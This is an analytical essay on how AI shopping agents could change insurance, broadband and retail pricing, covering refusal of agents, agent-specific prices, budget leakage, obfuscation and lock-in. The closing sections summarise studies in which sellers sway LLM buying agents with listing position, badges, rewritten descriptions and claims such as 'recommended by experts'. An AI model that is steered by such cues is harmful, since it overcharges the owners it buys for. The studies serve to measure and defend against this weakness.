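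Rules that require firms to offer online cancellation remove this obstacle more cheaply. In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The agency has since sought public comments on whether to start again. For now it brings individual cases under a 2010 law that requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle one such case, over Prime sign-ups and cancellations. Some states go further, including California, which requires firms to let people who subscribed online cancel online.

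Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives people who subscribe online a similar right to cancel online without unnecessary steps. The government planned to introduce the subscription rules in spring 2026, then delayed them to autumn 2026 at the earliest. The rules exclude insurance and other financial services that have their own regulator, but the FCA's rules on stopping automatic renewal already cover home and motor policies.

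Some British markets go further and let customers switch without contacting their old supplier. Since September 2024, households changing broadband provider have only had to contact the new one, which arranges the switch. A similar service for current accounts dates from 2013. An agent using these services never has to call the old supplier, which loses that chance to obstruct the switch. Where customers must cancel for themselves, an online cancellation button helps agents as much as people, but courts have not yet settled whether a firm may block software that a customer sends to press it.

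### When refusal pays

Whether a firm gains by refusing agents depends on what it would have earned from the customers they bring. In the two-year example, half of customers use agents, cover costs the insurer £300 a year, the introductory price is £267 and the renewal price is £400. An insurer that signs up 300 people a year gets 200 agent users, who stay for one year, and 100 non-users, who stay for two. It loses £33 on each agent user and earns £67 on each non-user, so it breaks even. If it could refuse the agent users and keep the rest, it would make about £6,700.

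So an insurer in a market with a loyalty penalty can gain by refusing agents even if its rivals admit them, because it loses only sales that would have lost it money. But an agent's owner can still fill in the form by hand, take the introductory price, and have an agent find a new insurer the next year. If all 200 did that, the insurer would again make no profit.

As more insurers refused agents, those still admitting them would serve only agent users and would have to charge £300. The rest would compete for people who sign up by hand. The result depends on what agent users do in their first year.

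| Half of customers have agents | Agent user's two-year bill | Non-user's two-year bill |
|---|---|---|
| No insurer refuses agents | £533 | £667 |
| Most refuse; agent users sign up by hand in the first year, then use an agent | £550 | £650 |
| Most refuse; agent users use an agent in both years | £600 | £600 |

Everyone paid £600 before anyone had an agent. Compared with that price, agent users save £67 if firms accept agents at sign-up, and £50 or nothing if firms refuse them. Refusal helps non-users because they pay for less of other people's discounts. These results assume accurate detection and full competition for new customers.

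Refusal works differently where each insurer must charge new and existing customers the same price, as in Britain. In the earlier example, two insurers compete in such a market and half of customers use agents. Suppose that all customers would pay up to £400, and that agent users split evenly between the insurers if neither admits agents. The table shows an insurer's average yearly profit per 100 customers in the market.

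| | Rival admits agents | Rival refuses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer admits agents | £2,500 | £7,500 |
| Insurer refuses agents | £2,500 | £5,000 |

If both insurers refuse agents, each makes twice as much as when both admit them, and every customer pays £400. But either one could make even more by admitting agents, because it would win all the agent users and leave its rival with only a quarter of the market. An insurer whose rival already admits agents gains nothing by refusing them. The incentive to be the first to admit agents grows with the number of firms. If ten insurers all refuse agents, each makes £1,000, but the first to admit them makes £5,500.

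Shared refusal is therefore unstable unless something keeps firms committed to it. An agreement among competitors to block agents would risk breaking competition law. A common standard for agents, such as a requirement to report deductibles, could be lawful and useful, but conditions that few agents can meet would have much the same effect as a joint refusal. Bishop (2026) noted in *Amazon's fight with Meta* that it is still unclear whether the big platforms will agree on shared rules. In insurance, the quick move from Insurify's block in September to conditional access in December suggests that outright refusal was hard to sustain, at least for sites that depend on new business. PYMNTS found that 49% of interested consumers would let an AI assistant handle both routine and large purchases, and a firm that refuses agents loses those sales to others.

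An insurer can avoid this problem by accepting agents that bring new customers but making it hard for agents to cancel existing policies. Rivals cannot undo this obstruction by admitting agents. In the example with a loyalty penalty, 100 of the insurer's 300 new customers have agents that will try to move them after a year. If a fifth of those attempts fail, 20 customers renew at £400 and the insurer makes an extra £2,000.

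If every insurer did the same, they would return the extra money to customers by competing for new ones. The introductory price would fall from £267 to £257, as it would if only 40% of customers had agents. An agent user who managed to switch would pay £514 over two years, and one who could not would pay £657, the same as a non-user.

Customers who expect cancelling to be difficult may not sign up, just as auto-renewal put off many readers in the European newspaper experiment. Insurers face less of this risk, because drivers must buy cover and few people check how to cancel before they sign up. An agent could check for them and omit from its list any firm that requires customers to cancel by phone.

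## Charging agent users different prices

An insurer that allows agents on its site can still use agent-specific pricing, which means quoting a different price because the buyer is using an agent. Suppose one of the neighbours fills in the insurer's form by hand and gets a quote of £267. An hour later, the neighbour's agent enters the same details on the same site and gets a quote of £300. If nothing else has changed, the £33 difference is due to agent-specific pricing.

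New-customer discounts and personalised pricing can also produce price gaps between agent users and other buyers. A new-customer discount depends on whether the buyer already has a policy with the firm, so a newcomer gets it with or without an agent. Personalised pricing depends on what the firm knows about an individual, such as an address or past purchases. Agent-specific pricing depends only on whether the buyer is using an agent, so a firm can apply it without knowing who the buyer is. Websites have used similar facts before. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) reports that some shops have charged phone users and computer users different prices, and that one site showed Apple users more expensive hotels than PC users.

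The argument that firms will price agent users separately rests on four premises:

1. Firms can recognise agent users.
2. Agent users respond differently to price from non-users.
3. The law and rival firms leave room for two prices.
4. Agent users cannot cheaply pose as non-users.

Even if all four hold, it is not obvious which group would pay more. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and older markets.

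### Which group would pay more

In textbook theory, a firm charges less to the group that is quicker to leave. It earns most from each group by charging c × e/(e − 1), where c is the cost of serving a customer and e is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%. Suppose an insurer spends £300 a year on each customer, and a 1% price rise loses it 4% of customers without agents and 16% of those with them. It would charge customers without agents £400 and agent users £320. Agent users would still save £80 a year, while the other customers would continue to pay the loyalty penalty.

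The formula treats each year's sale separately, so it leaves out the profit a firm expects when a new customer renews, which agent users don't bring. The next table returns to the two-year example, with full competition for new customers, half of whom use agents.

| | First year | Second year | Two-year bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prices for all newcomers: agent user | £267 | £267 | £533 |
| Same prices for all newcomers: non-user | £267 | £400 | £667 |
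| Agent-specific prices: agent user | £300 | £300 | £600 |
| Agent-specific prices: non-user | £200 | £400 | £600 |

With agent-specific prices, an agent user pays £100 more than a non-user in the first year and £100 less in the second. The first-year price is higher because the insurer expects no second-year profit from agent users that could fund a discount. The second-year price is lower because the insurer has to match what rivals would quote. Both groups pay the same total over the two years, so agent users no longer save money at non-users' expense.

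Separate prices can also save insurers the cost of signing up customers who switch. If each sign-up costs £30, rivals have to quote an agent user £330 for the second year, and the present insurer can keep the customer by matching that. Nobody then switches, and everyone pays £630 over two years, compared with an average of £645 in that market without separate prices.

The textbook answer is right in a market without competition for new customers. Agent users keep the full £100 saving at renewal, and non-users are no better off than before.

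### Recognising agents and measuring their response to price

Detection misses many agents that don't identify themselves, but a firm that wants to charge two prices can avoid this problem by giving agents a separate channel. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify, an online shopping platform, welcomed Muse when Amazon banned it in September.

How strongly agents respond to price depends heavily on the underlying model. *PriceBench* (2026) measured how much price affected the choices of language models acting as booking agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a coefficient of −7.02, and Qwen3 30B-A3B, a smaller Chinese model, had one of −0.40. In a standard model of choice, for a seller with a small market share, these figures are roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. By the formula above, an insurer facing only GPT-5.4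 agents would charge £350, while one facing only agents using the Qwen model would gain by raising its price until it reached some other limit.

Some models also responded oddly to price. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B hardly reacted to price below about $200. GPT-5.4 Nano tended to choose offers slightly more expensive than the cheapest, perhaps because it treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality. A seller could exploit either pattern, but only if it knew which model it was dealing with.

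Most of the models chose an option less often as its price rose. A customer who never looks at rivals' prices can't respond to them, so it is fairly safe to assume that agent users are more price-sensitive than other customers at renewal. The assumption is weaker for new policies, because people who fill in forms by hand are often comparing prices too.

### Discounts for customers who haggle

Long before AI agents existed, firms gave lower prices to customers who seemed likely to go elsewhere. For *Price Discrimination by Negotiation* (2022), Byrne, Martin and Nah hired 18 actors, who made 336 calls in March 2017 to 12 of the 13 electricity suppliers in Victoria, Australia. Every caller asked for a one-year contract for a two-bedroom flat with average use, so each would have cost a supplier about the same to serve. The callers asked for a price, then mentioned a competing offer and asked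 for a lower price.

Suppliers gave a discount in 93% of the calls. After allowing for differences between suppliers and callers, Byrne and colleagues estimated that asking for a quote by phone cut the annual bill by about 1.5% from the best price on the supplier's website. Haggling cut it by 4%, or about A$40. They calculated that this reduces a typical supplier's margin from 11% of the bill to 8%.

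Callers who cited a cheaper competing offer got lower prices. Callers who said they were switching from another supplier also got lower prices than those who said they had just moved to the city. The researchers suggest that suppliers expect new arrivals to know less about the market and to have less time to shop around because they need electricity. One of the three largest suppliers told a government inquiry that private offers were usually cheaper because only a limited number of customers got them, and that it could not afford to make them to everyone.

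These callers were prospective customers. Firms use the same tactic on existing ones through retention offers, which are discounts for customers who threaten to leave. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers in their fifth year who each pay £410 for cover that costs the insurer £300. Twenty of them call with a cheaper quote and will leave unless the price falls to £340.

| Insurer's policy | Yearly profit |
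|---|---|
| Refuse everyone; 20 customers leave | £8,800 |
| Offer £340 to those who threaten to leave | £9,600 |
| Offer £340 to all 100 customers | £4,000 |

The selective offer works because haggling takes effort, so the people who do it are mostly those who would leave. An agent can make the same call for an owner who would never have bothered, so a threat to leave becomes weaker evidence that the customer will. If the insurer refuses, it keeps £110 from each customer who was bluffing and nothing from the rest. If it gives in, it makes £40 from each caller. Giving in is therefore more profitable only if at least 64% of the callers would really leave. An agent with standing permission to switch makes a more credible threat than one that has to wait for its owner's approval.

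Byrne and colleagues also tested whether suppliers charged more to low-income households that receive an energy subsidy, and found no evidence of it. Those households still pay more on average because they search and haggle less. If they are also slow to get agents, a discount for agent users would widen the price gap.

### Posing as a non-user

Users who are charged more for using an agent have a reason to hide it. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) describes earlier models in which buyers avoid personalised prices by concealing their purchase records or paying to conceal how much they value a product. Firms cannot sustain an extra charge that is higher than what it costs users to hide their agents.

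In the two-year example, an insurer that recognised every agent user would charge them £300 at sign-up and charge others £200. If agent users could avoid the higher price by filling in the form by hand, which takes £10 worth of effort, they would all do so, and the introductory price would go back to £267. Filling in the form by hand would still save each of them £33 for £10 of effort, so they would keep doing it. The insurer would gain nothing, and each agent user would waste £10 a year.

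A lower price for agent users is easier to sustain. They have no reason to hide that they use an agent, and other customers can get the lower price only by using one too, which inattentive customers are likely to be slow to do.

Firms can also charge frequent switchers more without detecting whether they use software. American banks pay large bonuses to new credit card customers, and some people open a card for the bonus and then stop using it. American Express has long denied the welcome bonus on many of its cards to people who have held the same card before. Cardholders report that Chase usually turns down applicants who have opened five or more cards across all banks in the past two years. Credit reports list cards from every bank, so applicants cannot easily hide them.

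Insurers could try something similar by refusing the introductory price to anyone who was insured elsewhere last year. If they all did this, an agent user would get that price only once and would pay £300 in the second year. Half of the customers who got the discount would renew, so the discount would be £50 and the introductory price £250. Agent users would pay £550 over two years and non-users £650. These are the same bills as in the market where most insurers refuse agents and agent users sign up by hand in the first year.

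A limit on introductory prices that covers only an insurer's own former customers would be much less effective. With ten insurers in the market, an agent could get a customer ten introductory prices before running out. An industry-wide limit would need a shared record of who was insured where, and it would also penalise people who switched because their insurer had treated them badly.

### Agents that give away their owner's budget

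A seller that can learn a buyer's budget from the buyer's AI agent may charge that buyer more. Suppose a broadband firm is the only fibre supplier on a street, and each household costs it £300 a year to serve. Half of the households would pay up to £400 and the other half up to £360. If the firm can't tell them apart, it charges everyone £360 and makes £60 on each household, which earns it more than charging £400 and making £100 on only half of them. If the agents reveal the budgets, the firm charges the first half £400, so those households pay £40 more because they used an agent.

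*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether agents reveal their users' budgets. A language model shopped for headphones by chatting with a second model that played a sales assistant. The shop had five products, priced from about $50 to $400. After up to four rounds of conversation, a third model read the transcript and estimated the most the customer would pay. The experiment included 720 conversations, 60 for each of twelve instructions.

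Half of the instructions gave the agent one of six budgets between $50 and $500 and told it to keep the figure secret. The other half gave no figure and described a person instead, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers had matched each description to one of the six budgets.

| Intended budget | Average estimate, secret figure | Average estimate, description of a person |
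|---|---|---|
| $50 | $111 | $88 |
| $100 | $155 | $104 |
| $150 | $185 | $163 |
| $200 | $185 | $260 |
| $300 | $211 | $377 |
| $500 | $222 | $510 |

The estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar of intended budget when the agent had a description, but by only 21 cents when it had a secret figure. Alavi and Nozari call the cause role coherence, meaning that an agent shopping faithfully for a particular kind of person asks that person's questions. The student's agent expressed concern about a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and did not object to the price.

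The effect persisted in two checks. Removing words about money from the descriptions lowered the slope from 1.00 to 0.85. Removing everything in the transcripts that identified the customer, such as an occupation or hobby, lowered it to 0.93. So telling an agent to be discreet would not help much, because the clues are in what it asks about and which products it considers. The researchers suggest passing requests through an intermediary that makes them generic, or varying the description from one session to the next. Both would also make the agent's choices less tailored to the customer.

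A seller that charged the estimated budget would lose many sales, because the average estimate was above the intended budget for all six descriptions, by about $34 overall. The budgets belonged to invented people, so the experiment measured how well a model could guess the figure the researchers had in mind. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, and it may interpret its own writing style unusually well. No seller in the experiment changed its prices in response to the estimates.

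An agent also has more to ask about when shopping for headphones than for car insurance. To get a standard motor quote, it sends a form with an address, a car and a claims history, which leaves little room for revealing questions. Phone and broadband packages are closer to headphones because they have many optional features. If a second fibre supplier served the street, competition would also push both suppliers' prices towards £300, whatever they knew about the households.

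In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue instead that an agent can hide its owner by using its own account, a single-use card and a parcel locker, leaving a shop with no profile to base a price on. This would also remove the evidence customers need to prove discrimination. But Mukherjee and Chang accept that a delivery address, payment details or device traces can undo the anonymity. The protection is of little use against a loyalty penalty, because insurers need to know who and what they are covering, and a supplier already knows its customer at renewal.

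### Agents that give away urgency

Knowing an agent's deadline can be as useful to a seller as knowing its owner's budget. *Strategic Buying Agents* (Fu and Hu, 2026) finds that an agent that knows how prices tend to move should buy once the price is at or below a threshold, which changes over the time it has to shop.

For example, an agent might have three weeks to buy a policy. It gets one quote a week, equally likely to be anything from £300 to £340, and cannot go back to an earlier one. It should accept anything under £315 in the first week, anything under £320 in the second and whatever it gets in the third. It will pay about £312 on average, compared with £320 if it had only one week. But an insurer that knew the agent was in its last week could quote £340 and be sure of the sale.

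Fu and Hu tested their rules on 48,933 recorded prices for 367 Amazon products and found the rules competitive. Language models did better when they chose a rule and supplied its inputs than when they decided directly whether to buy or wait. The tests took past prices as given, so they did not account for sellers that learn to recognise waiting agents.

Owners can reduce the urgency their agents show by instructing them to act patiently. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI agents bargain over supply contracts, and distinguished the owner's actual patience from the patience the agent was told to show. The instructed patience had the strongest influence on how the two sides divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation the researchers could explain. An agent that starts a month before renewal and never mentions the date gives an insurer little urgency to exploit,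 although the current insurer already knows the date.

### When both sides use software

Insurers can also let software set each quote. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of what happens when such software meets a customer's agent. Each side's owner fixes a rule in advance. The seller promises to leave the customer a certain share of what the product is worth to them, and the customer's agent refuses any price that leaves the customer less than a set share.

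The two rules can conflict even when they use the same percentage. Suppose both require the price to be 20% below what the cover is worth to the customer. The insurer's software estimates that value at £450, so it quotes £360. The customer's agent estimates it at £400, so it rejects anything above £320. There is no sale, although the cover costs the insurer only £300 and a price of £310 would have suited both. Proof that the insurer followed its rule would not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about the value.

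Proof helps more when the customer's side fears that the seller is breaking its promise. In one of Xie's worked cases, a seller that cannot prove its restraint leaves its software free to charge more, and the customer's agent demands 25% of the value as protection. When the seller can prove its restraint, it commits to the lower price and the agent demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29%, before the cost of providing the proof, because it makes more sales. Proof that the seller's estimate is high can have the opposite effect, since it can justify a higher price.

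In Xie's model, an offer above the agent's limit also counts against the seller in future dealings, even if the agent turns it down. Sellers that value those dealings may therefore avoid high quotes. They have less reason to if they can start again under a new name, as insurers with several brands partly can.

Two field experiments that Xie cites show that separate prices can be both profitable and risky. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra trained a model of demand on a randomised pricing experiment at a large digital firm. They estimated that personalised prices would raise expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut customers' total benefit by 23%, although more than 60% of customers would pay less. Anderson and Simester studied people who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8%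 fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the firm's best customers reacted most. An insurer that advertised a price for agents would risk the same reaction from loyal customers who found out they had been overpaying.

### What the law allows

American law mostly lets firms charge people different prices, and the newest rules require disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 after surviving a free-speech challenge (Skadden, *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, 2026). A firm that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must show this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, with no overall cap (The Fashion Law, *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*).

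It is unclear whether a customer's use of an agent counts as personal data. *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* (Melcher, Culp and Jones) describes a broad definition that covers anything reasonably linkable to a consumer or their device. An agent logged in to its owner's account seems to fit that definition. A single price for everyone who comes through an agent interface is a harder case. Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) describes the act as covering prices set with data specific to the individual consumer, rather than general market conditions.

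The act also does not cover much of the loyalty penalty. It does not apply to insurers or other regulated financial firms, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Proskauer (2026) lists another exception for offers to certain existing subscribers below their contract price. A broadband company can therefore make a retention offer to a customer whose agent threatens to cancel, and it need not include a notice or tell anyone else.

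Where the notice does apply, it may help agents more than people, because an agent can read it, check the price again without logging in and take the lower price.

Other American rules may follow. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy warning that firms could break consumer protection law if they use personal data to set individual prices without disclosing that they do so. Legislators in at least 30 states have considered pricing bills this year (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*). Public suspicion also constrains firms. Walmart's chief executive felt the need to promise that "We price the product, not the person."

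### Would Britain's rule allow an agent price?

Britain's equal-price rule applies within each sales channel, so its wording would let an insurer open a separate channel for AI agents and charge lower prices there, for both new policies and renewals. The insurer would need a dedicated interface, because an agent that fills in the ordinary website would be using the ordinary channel.

Two insurers that each charge new and existing customers the same price illustrate what such a channel could do. Half of customers have agents, and those without will pay up to £400.

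| | Agent user's two-year bill | Non-user's two-year bill | Each insurer's yearly profit per 100 customers in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | £690 | £710 | £2,500 |
| Only one insurer opens an agent channel | £667 | about £755 | £4,167 for that insurer |
| Both open an agent channel | £600 | £800 | £2,500 |

A separate agent channel lets insurers win agent users without cutting the price for everyone. The first insurer to open one gains a lot if its rival keeps its old pricing, because it can win every agent user at £333 while charging its own non-users £400. Once the rival opens one too, competition pushes the agent price down to £300 and both insurers' profits return to where they started. Over two years, each non-user then pays £90 more and each agent user £90 less.

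The FCA would have grounds to object to separate prices for agent users, because its rules also bar systematic discrimination by length of stay. Most people using an agent channel would be recent switchers, and most long-standing customers would use the ordinary one, so pricing by channel could amount to pricing by tenure. It could also disadvantage other groups. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* points out that pricing by location can lead to higher prices for people with a certain skin colour. If older people use agents less, a discount for agent users would raise a similar problem with age.

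Non-users paying £400 could get the same cover for £300 by having an agent buy it through the agent channel, because existing customers count as new when they buy through another channel.

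## Harder comparisons and stronger lock-in

A firm that allows AI agents and quotes them the same price as everyone else can still protect its renewal income. It can make its offers harder to compare, so that an agent misjudges which is cheapest, or make leaving so expensive that switching to a cheaper offer elsewhere isn't worthwhile.

### Obfuscation, variety and hidden fees

Obfuscation means designing prices or products so that they are harder to compare. Suppose one of the neighbours gets three quotes for home insurance. The first insurer charges £300 and includes cover for lost phones, which the neighbour wants. This makes the quotes harder to compare, but it is honest variety because the neighbour values the extra cover. The second insurer quotes £270 and adds a compulsory £40 charge on the payment page. This hidden fee no longer misleads the neighbour once they see the total. The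 third insurer publishes every term, but its price combines a monthly charge, a set-up charge and a credit that depends on how the customer pays. This is obfuscation, because the neighbour has all the information but still has to calculate the price.

A rough test is whether the firm would keep the feature if every customer could work out the total cost of every offer without effort. The insurer would keep the phone cover and drop the credit.

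Firms often combine the two tactics by revealing compulsory fees late in a purchase (drip pricing). *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed a large field experiment on the ticket site StubHub. Showing the fees at the start led people to buy fewer and cheaper tickets, and the move to cheaper tickets explained at least 28% of the fall in revenue. An agent that always reported the full price would give its owner the same information. The experiment covered one site, so it shows how much people overspend there but not how much rivals would cut their prices.

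### Why confusion pays

In a made-up example, a phone contract costs a firm £25 a month to provide, and customers exceed their data allowance in half of all months. Firm A charges £30 every month. Firm B charges £10 in months when customers stay within their allowance and £70 when they exceed it, an average of £40. Each customer looks up what each contract would cost in a single month, picked at random for each firm, and chooses the lower figure. Every customer sees £30 for Firm A, but half of them see £10 for Firm B. Firm B therefore wins half the customers, although it charges them £10 a month more on average.

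Firm A cannot win them back by cutting its price to £26, because anyone who saw £10 would still choose B. If there are three firms like B instead of one, the chance that at least one shows £10 is seven in eight, so Firm A keeps only an eighth of the customers. Ran Spiegler studied customers of this kind in *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2006), where "agents" means people. In his model, firms respond to more competition by obfuscating more instead of cutting prices, and customers may end up worse off.

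A firm that makes its own price slow to find risks losing impatient customers, but Ellison and Wolitzky's *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation* gives two reasons why doing so can be profitable. Customers tire, so someone who has spent half an hour on one insurer's form is less willing to start another. Customers also cannot tell how much of the delay is deliberate, so a slow form makes them expect slow forms elsewhere.

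A switching agent would average Firm B's charges over the year and reject the firm. The agent also does not tire, and it can fill in several forms at once. Expecting delays elsewhere could still affect an agent with limited time or computing power, but much less than it affects a person.

### Computer parts on a price search engine

The nearest precedent is Pricewatch, a search engine that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. Dozens of small shops relied on it for most of their customers. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recorded its prices every hour from May 2000 to May 2001 and matched them with sales data from a retailer that ran two of the shops.

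Buyers of the cheapest memory modules were so sensitive to price that a 1% price rise cut a shop's sales by 17% to 33%, depending on which of the four categories studied the module was in. For the most closely studied module, a shop that fell from first to seventh on the list lost 83% of its sales of that module. With buyers this sensitive, the usual pricing formula gives sellers a margin of only 3% to 6%.

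Sellers looked for income that Pricewatch's ranking did not count. Pricewatch at first ranked shops on the item price alone, and shops commonly listed a module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then capped the charge for standard shipping at $11, and many shops charged exactly $11. One shop warned that it gave these orders lower priority and might take two weeks to deliver them. Others offered no warranty or charged 20% of the price to accept a return. Pricewatch later ranked modules on the price including shipping, which seemed to end the shipping trick.

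Shops also lowered the quality of what they listed. Most of the cheapest modules were poor, although shops could sometimes buy better ones for only $1 or $2 more. The cheapest processors came without a fan. An expert can attach one in under a minute, but a novice might fit it badly enough to ruin a $200 chip. Customers who clicked on a cheap module often reached a page that steered them towards better modules with higher margins. One shop selected several paid extras by default, and buyers had to untick them.

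The tactic worked for the retailer. Ranking high on the list for the cheapest module also brought in buyers for the better ones. Falling from first to seventh on that list cut sales of the medium-quality module by 66% and of the high-quality module by 51%. The retailer's average markup was about 12%, at least twice what the pricing formula implied.

Ellison and Ellison found two causes. First, buyers did not check every price. The retailer's two shops sold identical products, yet people buying the better modules tended to choose whichever shop ranked higher for the cheapest one. Second, price cuts attracted the least profitable customers. When one of the shops ranked first on a list for larger modules, 63% of its sales there were of the cheapest type, compared with 35% when it ranked tenth.

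An insurance example shows why this second effect protects profits. Suppose a basic policy costs £300 to provide, and half of an insurer's customers add an upgrade that earns it £40. If the customers attracted by a price cut bought the upgrade at the same rate, they would bring in an average of £20 each from upgrades, and insurers would cut the basic price to £280 and make no profit. But if only one in ten of them buys the upgrade, they bring in an average of £4 each, so insurers stop cutting at about £296 and make £16 on their average customer. Ellison's *Add-ons as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet* presents add-ons as a way to escape the textbook result that sellers of identical goods compete away their profits.

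Agents weaken both effects. An agent can open every shop's page, so a high ranking for a shop's cheapest product no longer helps sell its other products. It can also compare the prices of upgrades, which stay high only while checking a second shop takes effort. Ellison and Ellison noted that nobody could ask a search engine for a decent memory module with reasonable shipping, returns and warranty, but people can ask an agent for that.

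### How well agents work out the full price

Complicated pricing gains a firm nothing if every buyer works out the total exactly. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, proves this for a market where sellers can describe the same charges simply or confusingly. The description does not change what such buyers choose, so a seller loses whatever it spends on making it confusing.

Ning then tested a buyer that makes mistakes, the small open model Qwen3-8B. Two simulated sellers offered subscriptions with a monthly charge, a usage allowance, a set-up charge and a credit for heavy users. Each seller could add a markup of 0, 4 or 8 units a month, and could state its terms plainly, in a confusing order or in units that needed converting.

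| Help given to the model | Best offer chosen | Customer's gain once sellers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| None, short reasoning | 33% | −31 |
| None, longer reasoning | 58% | −1 |
| Calculator | 84% | 33 |
| Verified totals | 69% | 53 |

The model chose best with a calculator, but the customer gained most with verified totals. With the calculator, a seller whose rival used a reordered description and a markup of 4 could make 28 units of profit by reordering its own terms, but only 18 by stating them plainly. With verified totals, neither seller added a markup. This ranking is fragile, because when Ning resampled the contracts and recalculated how the sellers would behave, the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to 34 units.

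The calculator could add up only the charges the model entered. In one case, two contracts cost 167 and 288 units. The model left out some charges, arrived at 129 and 162, and bought the worse offer. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, but a few are enough to benefit a seller if they occur where its margin is high.

Some newer agents also choose worse products when shops reveal fees late. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested agents in imitation online shops. In one test, search results showed a product's basic price, and the price of the version the customer needed appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra, at a low reasoning setting, bought this product in 35 of 60 attempts, although a better one was available. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, also at a low setting, made the best purchase in 83% of attempts with late fees and in every attempt where the shop did not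 steer its choice. These agents had access to the full price but committed to a purchase before comparing it properly.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* argues that an agent that compares products correctly can still lead its owner to a mistake if it leaves the choice to them. Suppose a premium policy is worth £400 to a customer and costs £300, while a middling policy is worth £350 and costs £270. The premium policy is the better buy by £20. If the agent lists both, the customer may notice the £30 price difference more than the difference in cover and pick the middling policy. Someone who had seen the premium policy beside a very basic one might have chosen correctly. Muse asks its user to approve a purchase, so how it presents the options can matter as much as how it ranks them.

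### What an agent cannot find out in advance

Insurers can save money on quality that customers see only when they claim. Suppose two policies have identical wording, but one costs £300 and pays every valid claim in full, while the other costs £285 and underpays claims by 10%. If the average customer has £200 of valid claims a year, the second policy costs £5 more overall, but an agent reading the documents would choose it. Agents can more easily account for excesses, which rose in British motor insurance after the ban on higher renewal prices, because the policy states them. Pricewatch's sellers cut the quality of products whose price buyers watched closely, and agents could put insurers under the same pressure. It would help if firms or the agents' makers published records of how insurers settled past claims.

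Other prices depend on customer data that rivals don't have. A car insurer might set its renewal price using a year of driving recorded by a phone app. An agent could not get a comparable quote from another insurer until the driver had used that insurer's app for months, unless the driver could transfer the existing record.

Bundles with no equivalent are even harder to compare. Suppose one company sells broadband for £350 a year, and another sells it only with an exclusive sports channel for £450. To tell which is the better deal, the agent has to know whether its owner would pay £100 for the channel. A firm can create as many such differences as it likes.

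### Wording and position

Sellers were exploiting shopping software long before language models existed. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo's shopping engine for a memory module in 2001, the five lowest-priced listings came from shops that had got the engine to record their price as zero. Shoppers could see the real prices by clicking through, and these were 50% to 100% higher than Pricewatch's.

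A product's position and badges also affect whether a language model picks it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick a product for a typical person from a mock shop that displayed two rows of four. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could charge about 17% more. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance that a model would choose a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%.

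The researchers then had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, while the best one raised market share by 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote its text in each test, so the gains would probably shrink if every seller did.

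Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, directly measured how much more a seller could charge, which market share does not show. They gave models a choice between two matched products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. The table gives the extra price each sentence could support for headphones.

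| Sentence about the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

On a £300 policy, a best-seller claim with the same effect would be worth about £39 with GPT-4o and £5 with Claude Sonnet. If one agent became very popular, sellers could tailor their wording to its model. However, several of the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier work which found that when more sellers add text to manipulate AI search assistants, the assistants recommend all products less often, so sellers as a group gain nothing.

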